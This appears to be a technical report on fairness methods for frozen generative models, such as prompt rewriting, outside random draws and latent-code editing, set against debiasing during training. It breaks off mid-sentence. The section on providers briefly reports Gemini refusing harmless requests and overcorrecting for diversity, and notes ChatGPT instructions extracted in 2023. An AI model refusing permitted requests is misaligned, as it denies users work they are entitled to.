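# Fairness methods for pretrained generative models without retraining, compared with debiasing during training

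## What does fairness mean for a generative model, and what counts as retraining?

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new text, images or other data resembling its training data. Such models often depict some groups of people far more than others, and they attach stereotypes to the people they depict. For example, they tend to produce women when prompted for "a photo of a nurse" and men when prompted for a CEO. In-training debiasing tries to correct this by changing the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, either during the original training or in later rounds. Post-hoc methods keep a finished model "frozen", meaning that its weights don't change, and instead modify the prompt, the calculations inside the running model, or the outputs. The appeal of working with a frozen model is mostly practical, because few users can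 pay to train a large model and companies that sell access to one seldom let customers alter it.

### How the models produce their outputs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Only the generator is used after training. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (Tan, Shen and Zhou, 2020) treats the generator as a fixed function that turns a latent code, a list of random numbers, into an image, so the same code always gives the same image. The balance of men and women in the output therefore depends on which codes go in and on how the generator divides up the latent space, the set of all possible codes. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2019) shows a sample of faces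 from a GAN trained on celebrity photographs. An attribute classifier, a separate model that labels images by perceived gender, classified 67% of them as female.

A diffusion model works by removing noise. During training, developers add random noise to real images and a network learns to predict what they added. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise, asks the network for its prediction, subtracts part of it, and repeats. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, use 40 such steps. The predicted noise also yields a rough estimate of the finished image at any point along the way:

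x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε) / √ᾱₜ

Here xₜ is the noisy state at step t, ε is the predicted noise, and ᾱₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the original signal remains. The estimate is useful for fairness work because a method can run a classifier on it and act on the result long before the image is complete.

Stable Diffusion, the model behind much of the research, does all this in a compressed latent space and converts the result to pixels at the end. Words enter through a text encoder, usually CLIP, a model that places captions and matching images close together in one numerical space. The encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, again a list of numbers, and the noise-predicting network consults that embedding at every step. Guidance then strengthens the prompt's hold. The network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the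 difference:

ε_guided = ε_without + w · (ε_with − ε_without)

The guidance scale w sets the strength of the guidance, and Kim and colleagues use 7.5. One can add a push towards another property, such as perceived age, at the same place.

Bias can enter at more than one of these points. *LightFair* (2025) compares the text embeddings of 80 occupations with the average embeddings of male and female images, and generates 500 images for each occupation. Occupations with more unequal distances to the two averages also had more unequal numbers of men and women in their images. On six occupations, the noise-predicting network increased the imbalance it received from the text encoder. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the compression stage may also contribute, by discarding details of skin tone or facial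 structure that were rare in the training data. This is plausible, but the survey does not measure it.

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time, without a noise schedule or a separate text encoder of this kind. The prompt is the start of the text. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, a sampling rule picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how often the sampler picks less likely tokens. Bias appears as lopsided probabilities, so after a sentence about a bear, "he" may be many times more likely than "she".

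### Bears, cats and pronouns

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, tested almost exactly that case on six language models that were prominent in late 2025. In each prompt, an animal says that it must go somewhere, and the model continues the story from the animal's arrival in up to three sentences. The researchers used seven animals (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig and rabbit) and four destinations (farm, kitchen, river and store), and ran every combination 50 times at each temperature. Five models had three temperature settings and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had two, which makes 23,800 stories. Software then identified the pronouns that referred to the animal, and it scored 0.95 out of 1 against 200 stories that the researchers had labelled by hand.

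In 57.2% of the stories the animal had no gender, either because the model wrote "it" or because it repeated a noun such as "the pig". The animal was masculine in 40.6% of stories (9,673) and feminine in 2.2% (513). The share of stories with no gender ranged from 33.0% for GPT-5.1 to 85.3% for OLMo3, but no model made the animal feminine in as many as 4% of its stories. GPT-5.1 made 65.2% of its animals masculine, compared with 40.2% for GPT-4o, an older model from the same developer. Changing the temperature made little difference, so adding randomness alone does not correct the imbalance.

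People also favor masculine characters, but less strongly. In an earlier survey, 1,327 readers of the online magazine *The Pudding* completed a nearly identical story, and 39.8% of their animals were masculine and 13.4% feminine. Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to produce a feminine character. This slightly overstates the gap, because the survey used only the river, while the models' average covers all four places. On river stories alone, 2.8% of the models' animals were feminine, which makes the gap closer to fivefold, and 31.6% were masculine, a smaller share than in the readers' stories. Among animals given a gender, however, 92% of the models' were masculine, compared with 75% of the readers'.

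The reason the models avoid gender is less certain. Walsh told UW News (*AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories*, 2026) that the team hypothesizes that developers deliberately made the models neutral, but that the models are largely proprietary and outsiders can only probe them. If the hypothesis is right, an attempt at fairness removed most of the gendered characters and left the gender imbalance among those that remained worse than in human writing.

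### Meanings of fairness

Whether those stories are unfair, and how badly, depends on what one counts. The sensitive attribute is the property at issue, here gender. The target distribution is the share of outputs that someone has decided each group should have. The most common target gives each group an equal share, which Smith and colleagues call demographic parity. For the animal stories, someone must still decide whether "it" counts as a group with its own share.

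A target can instead match a real population, so that the proportion of women among generated engineers equals the proportion in the workforce or the census. Smith and colleagues cite an audit in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within a 5% band of US workforce figures. For an occupation that is 90% male, a generator would have to show 10 women in every 100 images to match the workforce but 50 to reach parity, so it cannot meet both targets. User studies suggest that images shift people's beliefs about who does a job, which is a reason to match the workforce, but a generator that does so also keeps presenting today's exclusions as normal. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) leave the choice to the user, who declares a target that an auditor can then check. This seems sensible, because measurement cannot show which target is right.

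Smith and colleagues found that papers largely adopt targets such as 50:50 without defending them. Smith and colleagues also distinguish target fairness, which measures the distance to an ideal, from threshold fairness, which sets in advance how much distance is acceptable. Without a threshold, any reduction in the distance can count as success.

Stricter definitions come from image reconstruction, where a true image exists to compare with. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, start from a notorious failure: a program called PULSE sharpened a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. Write x for the true image, y for the blurred one, x̂ for the reconstruction and c for a group. They define:

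- Representation demographic parity: Pr(x̂ ∈ c | x ∈ c) is the same for every group. Members of each group come back as members of that group equally often.
- Proportional representation: Pr(x̂ ∈ c) = Pr(x ∈ c) for every group. The outputs have the same make-up as the inputs.
- Conditional proportional representation: Pr(x̂ ∈ c | y) = Pr(x ∈ c | y) for every group and every blurred image. The make-up matches even among people whose blurred photographs look identical.

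The first two conflict whenever one group is a majority and blurring can make group membership unclear. Suppose 80% of the animals in a collection are dogs and 20% are cats, and each species is reconstructed correctly with the same probability r, as representation demographic parity requires. Dogs then make up 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) of the output, which equals 0.8 only if r = 1, meaning that the species is always reconstructed correctly. Real systems do much worse than this conflict requires. PULSE, using a generator trained on that 80:20 mix, turned 80% of the cats into dogs and 2% of the dogs into cats.

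Pursuing accuracy is part of the problem. If a cat is at most twice as likely as a dog to produce a given blurred picture, the 80% prior still makes "dog" the better guess, with a probability of at least 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds. A program that always takes the better guess therefore draws only dogs. Jalal and colleagues propose drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called posterior sampling. It satisfies conditional proportional representation for every possible grouping at once, without anyone having to name the groups beforehand. Unless reconstruction is perfect, no method can do the same for representation demographic parity, because it can't be satisfied both when people are grouped as white and Asian and when they are grouped as white, South Asian and East Asian.

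Representation demographic parity can also hold when the output is skewed. In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) imagine several equal groups, each reconstructed correctly half the time, with every error from the other groups reconstructed as the first group. Parity holds, yet the first group makes up half of all outputs, however many groups there are. They therefore measure proportional representation as well. They also test diversity, requiring that a method favour no group when the input carries no information about the attribute. A text prompt such as "a doctor" is such an input. There is no true image to compare the output with, so representation demographic parity has no direct counterpart in text-to-image work. The diversity test, however, is easy to apply there and is close to what most papers on image generators measure.

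Fairness can also mean equal quality. *LightFair* requires that images of female and male doctors get the same quality score, since a generator could draw women half the time and still draw them badly. Papers usually measure quality across a whole set of images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with a reference collection; lower is better. If the reference collection is 90% male, a balanced set of good images can get a worse FID than a biased set. Choi and colleagues avoid this by comparing generated images with the balanced data they want the model to match.

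A language model can write equally good stories about equal numbers of heroines and heroes and still treat them differently. In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues examined children's stories by language models and found that attributes concerned with appearance rose by 55.26% when the protagonist was a girl instead of a boy. Fairness can therefore also mean the absence of stereotyped or unequal treatment, and measuring it requires examining what a model writes about each group.

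### Measuring the distance from a target

Fairness measures for classifiers do not apply directly to generative models, because a generator makes no decision about a person that could be right or wrong. *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2021) instead measures fairness by comparing the share of each group in a model's output with the share it ought to have. Two such comparisons are the most common.

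Tan and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a uniform distribution. For k groups with measured shares p₁ to pₖ it is

KL = Σ pᵢ · ln(k · pᵢ)

For a 10:90 split this gives 0.1 · ln 0.2 + 0.9 · ln 1.8, or about 0.37. Perfect balance scores 0. They used this measure to show that a GAN can exaggerate the imbalance in its training data. For the attribute "Black", the score was 0.576 in a set of face photographs and 0.603 in the output of a GAN trained on it. If the logarithms are natural, those scores correspond to shares of roughly 2.5% and 1.8%, so a small increase near the top of the scale can mean the loss of more than a quarter of a minority's images.

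The fairness discrepancy (FD), which Choi and colleagues introduced, is the ordinary straight-line distance between measured shares p and target shares q:

FD = √( Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² )

A 10:90 split differs from a 50:50 target by 0.4 in each group, so its Euclidean distance from the target is √(0.16 + 0.16), or about 0.57. For a 36:64 split, the distance is about 0.2. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) point out in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* that every such measurement depends on an attribute classifier, whose errors can be large enough to matter.

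The name covers more than one formula, unfortunately. *Debiasing Diffusion Model* (2025) computes FD as the plain difference in one group's share, which for two groups is smaller by a factor of √2. Tan and colleagues give the name "fairness discrepancy" to their KL score plus a penalty for disturbing attributes nobody meant to change. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, report a score on which higher is better, and Nizam and Davis leave out the square root. The same outputs can therefore look quite different from paper to paper:

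| Measure, for two groups and a 50:50 target | 50:50 | 36:64 | 10:90 | 0:100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from uniform | 0 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| FD as straight-line distance | 0 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| FD as difference in one share | 0 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Sum of squared differences (Nizam and Davis) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Fairness score (Fu and colleagues; higher is better) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0 |

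KL divergence makes a moderate imbalance look almost harmless. A 36:64 split scores 6% of the maximum KL divergence but 28% of the maximum FD. The maximum FD rises with the number of groups, from 0.71 for two to 0.87 for four, so FD scores for race and gender are not directly comparable.

The order of counting and averaging also affects the score. *Debias Anything* (2026) uses counts from an earlier audit to estimate the gender FD of an uncorrected Stable Diffusion 1.4. Nurses and receptionists were nearly always women (FD 0.71 each), firefighters were mostly men (0.63), and doctors varied with the wording of the prompt (0.32), which gives a mean of 0.59. If the images had been pooled before counting, the female nurses would have cancelled out the male firefighters. Even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.06 on average by chance with 100 images per profession, the number Kim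 and colleagues generate.

### From a prompt box to a new model

The ways of acting on any of these measures form a scale, according to how far they reach into the model.

1. API access only. The user sends text and receives an output, and can rewrite the prompt or discard unwanted results. Nizam and Davis work this way, on closed systems such as DALL-E 2 as well as on open ones.
2. Reading and altering internals while the model runs. Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, compute steering vectors in advance from contrasting prompts and use them to shift the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates on the way to an image. Kim and colleagues adjust the text embedding during denoising.
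3. Training a small add-on beside a frozen model. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into separate features, and leaves the diffusion model as it was.
4. Closed-form weight edits. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) solves an equation for new values of the matrices that connect text to image, so that selected words produce a different result and other words change as little as possible. The calculation involves no training loop, but the model comes out with different weights.
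5. Fine-tuning. Training resumes on a finished model with a fairness objective. *LightFair* does this to the text encoder with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns a compact correction to the weight matrices.
6. Training from scratch. Choi and colleagues start from random weights and give training examples more or less influence according to how typical they are of a small reference collection.

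This report calls a method post-hoc if it leaves the generator's own weights unchanged, even if something else had to be trained or fitted. Add-ons are therefore post-hoc, while closed-form edits count as in-training methods. LoRA also counts as in-training because it adds its correction directly to the model's weight matrices, even when engineers store that correction in a separate file. Any such line is a little arbitrary, and someone who can read a model's activations can usually overwrite its weights too, but this one is simple to check by comparing the weights before and after.

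Other authors define retraining differently, usually because they are concerned about a different burden. Kim and colleagues use "training-free" strictly, and object that FairGen, which is advertised as plug-and-play, first needs a trained adapter. Fu and colleagues call their method training-free "with respect to the diffusion model", although it fits a projection to labelled prompts. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) calls closed-form edits "retraining-free", while *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same edits as direct updates to the parameters, and Smith and colleagues group them with fine-tuning. "Lightweight" is used even more loosely. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) uses the word in its subtitle to describe a post-hoc method, while *LightFair* applies it to fine-tuning with a quarter of the usual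 training burden.

Components added to a pretrained model cause the most confusion about what counts as retraining. Fair Mapping trains one small linear layer that corrects the text embedding and leaves the image generator unchanged. Fu and colleagues list it under fine-tuning, Kim and colleagues under training-based methods, and Smith and colleagues under manipulation of embeddings. Nizam and Davis count small trainable modules beside a frozen model as "weight refinement". Fair Mapping is post-hoc if the test is whether the generator's own weights stay the same, though its added layer still needs training.

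## How far does rewriting the prompt go?

Rewriting the prompt requires access only to the model's text input, but it works only if the generator produces what the new words describe. Prompt methods differ mainly in how each pictured person's attribute is chosen: by the generator itself, by a random draw beforehand, or by a program that keeps a running count of the attributes.

### Asking the model to vary its images

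The mildest intervention adds a general request, such as "irrespective of their gender", to "a photo of a lawyer". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *ITI-GEN*, using five prompts (a headshot of a person, professor, doctor, worker or firefighter) and 200 images per prompt for each attribute. The request lowered the KL divergence from an even gender split from 0.343 to 0.143, roughly the difference between an 11:89 split and a 24:76 split. But the divergence rose for some other attributes, from 0.308 to 0.644 for pale skin and from 0.111 to 0.693 for moustaches. Since 0.693 is the maximum for two groups, practically all the images for any one prompt must have had the same moustache label. Mentioning an attribute evidently changes how often it appears, but doesn't reliably make the images more balanced.

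A more specific instruction lists the groups and tells the model to pick one. *DebiasPI* (Bonna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers a newspaper editor who uses DALL-E 3 and cannot retrain it. ChatGPT wrote 200 headlines about career success, with no names, genders or races, and DALL-E 3 was asked to illustrate each one. Without intervention, all but three of the pictures showed a man, usually a White man. When the prompt listed "male" and "female" as options, 71% showed men, and when it also asked for 50% of each, 56% did. A fair coin tossed 200 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in ten, so the instruction came close to working for gender.

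It worked less well for race. Given nine options and a request for equal shares, DALL-E 3 still produced few Indigenous, Southeast Asian or Pacific Islander people. Listing the options also unexpectedly led it to split 93 of 200 images into two panels, showing the person before and after success. In 14 of these, the person's skin tone changed between the panels, becoming lighter each time.

DALL-E 3 probably had help with this task, because GPT-4 writes the prompts it receives in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), and could do the choosing. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* that a generator without such help does much worse. They asked HiDream-O1-Image, an open-weight generator, for professional headshots of people working in medicine. The target distribution gave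 an equal share to each of 16 groups, formed by combining two genders, two ages (young and old) and four races. GPT-5.5 classified the images by these attributes.

| Prompt method (HiDream, 1,000 images each) | Headshots: groups reached | Headshots: image matches request | Group photos: compositions reached | Group photos: any permitted composition | Group photos: image matches request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
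| Plain prompt | 3 of 16 | – | – | – | – |
| Instruction to pick at random | 5 of 16 | – | 6 of 8 | 2.8% | – |
| Outside random draw | 16 of 16 | 97.4% | 8 of 8 | 62.4% | 21.9% |

The plain prompt produced only young women. The second method added an instruction to choose one of the 16 categories "uniformly at random" and to make each equally likely across separate generations. This produced older women as well as young ones, but no men, and none of the 1,000 people was labelled White. For the third method, a program outside the model drew a group at random and wrote it into the prompt, for example "a young Asian woman", and the results included every group.

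### Why the random draw belongs outside the model

An instruction to randomise is the same text every time, so only the starting noise changes from one image to the next. Ordinary training on captioned pictures doesn't teach a generator to use that noise to choose among listed categories with equal probability. The generator also can't compensate for earlier images, because it has no record of them. If the category is instead chosen at random outside the generator and written into the prompt, the text changes between images and the generator only has to depict the person described, which is much closer to what it was trained to do.

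The advantage can be put in a formula. Let qᵢ be the target share of group i, and let c(j | i) be the probability that a prompt naming group i yields an image of group j. The expected share of group j in the output is then

pⱼ = Σᵢ qᵢ · c(j | i)

If the generator always follows the rewritten prompt, the shares equal the target, however biased the generator is by default. If it fails to follow the prompt in a fraction f of cases, each group's expected share is within f of its target. For the HiDream headshots, f is 2.6%. An error of 2.6 percentage points would be small for gender, where the target is 50%, but serious for any one of the 16 groups, where the target is only 6.25%.

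Jiang and colleagues found that nearly all failures concerned race, especially when the prompt asked for a Hispanic or Latino person. GPT-5.5 labelled 46.9% of the images from those prompts as Asian when the generator was Flux-2-dev and 22.4% when it was Qwen-Image-2512. Some of these failures may come from the labelling, because the classifier had to choose one of four races from appearance alone and there is no single Hispanic appearance.

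Compliance fell much further in photographs of three people. The researchers permitted eight compositions, which combined three choices: two women and one man, or two men and one woman; a Hispanic or an Asian adult alongside one White and one Black adult; and one older adult or none. When an outside draw chose the composition, 62.4% of images had one of the eight permitted compositions, but only 21.9% had the one requested. A filter can still use the other 40% or so of images that had a permitted composition.

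The prompts gave totals, such as "2 women and 1 man", but did not specify which person had which combination of attributes, which may have made the task harder. An attribute specified for one person can also affect how the model depicts another. In an example OpenAI gives for DALL-E 3, a woman plays the violin beside a guitarist. Changing the guitarist from Asian to African also changed the apparent race of the violinist, whose race the prompt did not specify.

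### Counting what has been produced

Even with perfect compliance, random draws leave the balance to chance. If a program draws 50 people with equal odds of a man or a woman, it gets a split of 20:30 or worse about one time in five. A user who needs a balanced set can avoid this by keeping count, and DebiasPI automates the counting:

1. The user sets the number of images wanted from each group.
2. The program sends the text and the list of groups, and the model picks a group and makes an image.
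3. The program identifies the group, either by asking the model what it depicted or by running a separate classifier, and subtracts one from that group's number.
4. When a number reaches zero, the program tells the model to stop using that group.

In a run of 50 images with nine races, this method produced five or six images of each race. When asked for 90% women, it produced 45 women and five men, which a separate gender classifier confirmed. Bonna and colleagues say the method also meets its race targets exactly, but when they asked for 90% White faces, 40 of the 50 images (80%) were White.

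The model can pick any group whose allowance hasn't run out, so the groups it picks most often appear early. In the nine-race run, it had generated all six of its allotted Black people by the 35th image and produced none afterwards. DebiasPI therefore balances the batch as a whole, and someone who looks at only the first ten images may see little improvement. Dividing the job into smaller batches, each with its own allowances, reduces the problem.

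Counting the model's choices doesn't help if the generator fails to draw some of them. When Bonna and colleagues balanced race, every skin tone came out medium brown. When they set a target heavily skewed towards light skin, DALL-E 3 still produced none of the four palest shades on the ten-shade Monk scale. Both tests used only 50 images, but they suggest a weakness in relying on the model's own labels, which can be perfectly balanced even when the faces are not.

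### Finding out what a prompt leaves open

All these methods need someone to name the attributes beforehand. Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, give that job to a language model, which reads the prompt and lists the attributes it leaves open along with their possible values. The mathematics treats the generator's output as a mixture over a hidden attribute z:

p(x | y) = Σ p(x | z, y) · p(z | y)

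Here y is the prompt and x the image. The bias lies in p(z | y), the proportions in which the generator fills in details z that the prompt omits, so the method replaces that term with a distribution the user chooses. It draws one value of z for each image and adds it to the prompt, as in "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary". This is the same outside draw as before, but with the choice of what to draw automated.

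The distribution can be uniform, or it can be based on employment statistics and flattened by an adjustable amount. The formula is equivalent to making group i's probability proportional to wᵢ raised to the power 1/T, where wᵢ is the group's share of the workforce. For an occupation that is 90% male, T = 1 keeps the 90:10 split, T = 2 gives 75:25, and very large values approach equality. Someone still has to choose T, which sets where the distribution falls between matching the workforce and matching an ideal. The experiments used only the uniform version.

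Twenty people rated sets of nine images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 on a five-point scale. Using GPT-4o to find the open attributes in occupation prompts raised the diversity score from 2.79 to 3.92 and left image quality unchanged, but lowered the score for following the prompt from 4.08 to 3.79. In a separate test with 210 portraits of CEOs, the share of White men fell from about 86% to 24%. Sakurai and Sato report that no group exceeded 15%, but they count "White" and "Caucasian" as different groups.

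The result depends on the quality of the language model's list. DeepSeek-V3 listed only one gender for 35 of 131 occupations, so there was no other gender to choose. This probably explains why, with DeepSeek-V3, women made up at least 94% of the images of nurses, about the same as with no intervention. GPT-4o listed at least two genders for every occupation.

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) gives the language model outside knowledge. It stores about 1,200 short statements about stereotypes, their opposites and non-Western cultural practices, and retrieves the five most relevant to a prompt. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt using these statements, and a second call to GPT-4o scores the new version for bias and inclusiveness. The program accepts a rewrite if it scores at least 0.75 out of 1 and its embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 to the original's. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times.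 If a user asks for "a female nurse", the rewriter must keep the nurse female and vary only details the prompt doesn't specify.

On 100 prompts about occupations, the results varied widely between generators. For combinations of race, gender and age, KL divergence from a uniform distribution fell from 1.86 to 1.48 on SD Lightning but rose from 1.83 to 2.21 on Gemini 3 Pro. On GPT-Image-1, age balance improved but racial balance got worse. The paper's figures for GPT-5-image are identical to those for GPT-Image-1 in every row, so one set is probably a copying error. The paper's conclusion that the method "consistently and substantially" reduces bias does not fit these results.

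One likely reason is that the loop checks only the prompt, not the images. *KG-FairDiff* defines fairness by the attributes in the images, but it uses GPT-4o's score as a substitute and does not establish whether the two are correlated. A prompt rewritten to specify a middle-aged male nurse may seem free of stereotype, yet every image made from it will show a middle-aged man. The paper's own explanations are conflicts with the generators' built-in diversity measures and conflicts among the retrieved statements. It does not test GPT-4o rewriting without the stored knowledge, so how much that knowledge contributes is also uncertain.

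### Replacing words with learned tokens

Some attributes are hard to specify in a prompt. Everyday language lacks words for six grades of skin tone, and image generators handle negation badly, so "a person without glasses" tends to produce a person with glasses. When Zhang and colleagues specified in the prompt whether the person wore glasses, the KL divergence was 0.371, almost the same as the unmodified model's 0.375.

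Their method, ITI-GEN, learns from pictures instead. For each category it takes about 25 reference images and trains three artificial tokens, each a list of 768 numbers, to go after the user's prompt. For a pair of categories i and j, training minimises

1 − cos(Iᵢ − Iⱼ, Pᵢ − Pⱼ) + max(0, 0.8 − cos(P, T))

Iᵢ is the average CLIP embedding of the reference images in category i, Pᵢ the average embedding of the prompts containing that category's tokens, P any one of those prompts, and T the original prompt. The first part makes the difference between the prompts point in the same direction as the difference between the images. The second penalises tokens that change the prompt's meaning too much. Training takes about five minutes for one attribute and leaves the generator frozen. To get a balanced output, a program then draws equally from each category's prompts.

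ITI-GEN reduced the divergence for glasses to 0.0002. For the 16 combinations of gender, age, glasses and smiling, its divergence was 0.094, compared with 0.476 when the prompt named the attributes and 1.311 for a general request. But the user must be able to feed embeddings to the model, which a closed product with only a text box does not allow.

Gallo Fernández, Matișan and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "ITI-GEN"*, confirmed most of this but found that ITI-GEN does not cope with many attributes at once. Training time grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and some combinations never appear properly. The tokens also pick up whatever else distinguishes the reference images, so the method could not separate gender from baldness. The measurements themselves depend on the attribute classifier. For moustaches, the divergence was 0.281 when CLIP classified the images,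 but zero when the researchers labelled them by hand.

Gallo Fernández and colleagues handle negation with a simpler method that needs no training. They replace the prediction without a prompt in the guidance formula with the prediction for "eyeglasses", so each step moves away from glasses. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred this method's images to ITI-GEN's 57% of the time, although ITI-GEN had the better FID (54.9 against 65.1). The researchers suspect that FID favours ITI-GEN because its training faces resemble the reference collection.

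### What the providers did

Companies have used system-level measures of this kind since at least July 2022, when OpenAI announced one in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. The technique applies when a prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". With it, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement did not explain how the technique worked or give the starting rate, so we can't tell how balanced the images became.

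OpenAI disclosed more about DALL-E 3. It reported in the system card that the model by default over-represents people who appear White, female and young, and that ChatGPT rewrites prompts that leave these details unspecified. Early versions overdid this, sometimes adding people to scenes or giving human features to non-human things. OpenAI also tested a second round of rewriting by GPT-4, which raised its internal score for desired behaviour from 64.0 to 75.3, but launched DALL-E 3 without it, partly because it added delay.

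In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's images of people, three weeks after introducing them. Gizmodo (2024) described pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and an apparent refusal to show white people. Google's senior vice president, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), admitted in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that some of the images were "inaccurate or even offensive". Google's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, was that its efforts to show a range of people had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Google attributed the inappropriate diversity to tuning, which can mean changing the model's weights or adding instructions. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against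 applying one demographic target to every request, by any method, than against prompt rewriting in particular.

OpenAI still rewrites image prompts automatically in 2026. According to *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's developer documentation describes the practice, and the system returns the new text in a field called "revised_prompt". It is less clear whether OpenAI still adds demographic details. Instructions extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023 included a rule to assign ancestries with "EQUAL probability", but that rule was gone a month later. In its March 2025 system card, OpenAI still aims to show a broader range of people, says that explicit user preferences should prevail, and acknowledges that the results may not match particular populations.

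Balanced images alone don't show whether a provider rewrote the prompt. In *KG-FairDiff*'s tests, GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 3 Pro produced nearly equal numbers of men and women across all occupations before any intervention. So did Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, whose weights anyone can download and run without a provider rewriting the prompt.

### Overriding the user

The main objection to hidden rewriting is that it changes a request without the user's consent. Popular AI collects such complaints. One developer asked for a child called Kate making pizza with friends, and the system gave the children five different ethnic identities, which the developer had wanted to leave unspecified. Another user's storyboard characters changed ethnicity from one image to the next. A new random draw for every image produces such changes, so for a story the system should draw once per character.

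Rewriting also has drawbacks unrelated to demographics. Popular AI also describes an experiment in which 1,891 participants wrote prompts to try to reproduce a target picture. Automatic rewriting removed 58% of the advantage that DALL-E 3 had over DALL-E 2 without it.

Leaving the prompt alone isn't neutral either, because the generator then fills in unspecified details based on its training, as it did with DALL-E 3's almost entirely male success stories. A system can also limit its rewriting to attributes the user left open, show the revised prompt, and let the user reject it. This would answer most of the complaints, especially if the user sees the new prompt before the image is made.

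A rule that rewrites the prompt whenever race is unspecified would not have prevented the Gemini failure, because a prompt for a German soldier in 1943 does not mention race. FairT2I has the same weakness because it instructs the language model to give all the relevant values of each unspecified attribute, including those that the setting rules out. To be historically accurate, a rewriter has to account for what the scene implies as well as what the prompt states. None of the tests of DebiasPI, FairT2I or *KG-FairDiff* measured how often it would do this correctly.

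## Can bias be edited out of a frozen model's internal representations?

Prompt rewriting changes only a generator's input. A user who runs the model directly can also change the values it computes while generating an image. Tan and colleagues did this in 2020, in the paper that framed the problem as fairness "without retraining". They worked on a GAN, so they balanced the generated faces by balancing the latent codes.

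### Moving latent codes

Their method, latent distribution shifting, assumes that a flat boundary divides the latent space for each yes-or-no attribute, for example with glasses on one side and no glasses on the other. It has five steps:

1. Generate 50,000 faces with a GAN called StyleGAN2 and score each one with an attribute classifier.
2. Take the codes with the highest 2% and lowest 2% of scores, and fit the flat boundary that best separates them. Its normal n is a list of numbers of length 1 that points straight across the boundary.
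3. Move new random codes to a fixed distance α on the desired side.
4. Run the classifier on the resulting faces and discard the codes that gave the wrong attribute.
5. Fit a Gaussian mixture, a sum of ten bell-shaped clouds, to the remaining codes of each group, and draw the same number of codes from every group's mixture.

The formula for the third step is

z_edit = z − (n·z)n + αn

The product n·z measures how far the code z lies from the boundary. Real codes have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If n = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (2, −1), then n·z = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Subtracting 0.4n puts the code on the boundary at (1.76, −1.32). From there, adding αn with α = 3 moves it to (3.56, 1.08), 3 units from the boundary. With α = −3, it ends up at (−0.04, −3.72), in the other group. The code's position parallel to the boundary never changes, so in theory the edit should change only the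 attribute.

For the attribute "Black", the correction lowered the GAN's imbalance score from 0.603 to 0.0003. If the score uses natural logarithms, the share of Black faces rose from roughly 2% to within about 1.5 percentage points of 50%. For the eight groups formed by race (Black or not), age and gender, the score fell from 0.726 to 0.016. But the same classifiers picked the examples for the boundary, filtered the codes and, it seems, scored the final images, so any systematic mistakes they make would not show up in these figures.

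Tan and colleagues also removed one component at a time:

| Imbalance score (lower is better) | Age and glasses | Black and gender |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected GAN | 0.408 | 0.608 |
| Without moving the codes | 0.050 | 0.029 |
| Without the classifier filter | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Without the Gaussian mixture | 0.012 | 0.027 |
| Full method | 0.008 | 0.010 |

Without moving any codes, the method removed 88% of the imbalance for age and glasses and 95% for race and gender. Most of the improvement therefore comes from sorting codes into groups and drawing equally from each, much like a random draw outside the model. The edit supplies more varied examples of rare groups. Tan and colleagues call the edit very important in every case, but the filter mattered more for race and gender. They need the filter because the attribute score doesn't always change linearly with the code's position.

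### Editing the prompt's embedding

In text-to-image diffusion models, researchers usually edit the prompt's embedding or the layers that use it. Fu and colleagues change the embedding before sampling begins. Their method, FairImagen, uses fair principal component analysis. It starts from prompts labelled by group, such as "a lady playing computer", and looks for a limited set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix P, that minimise

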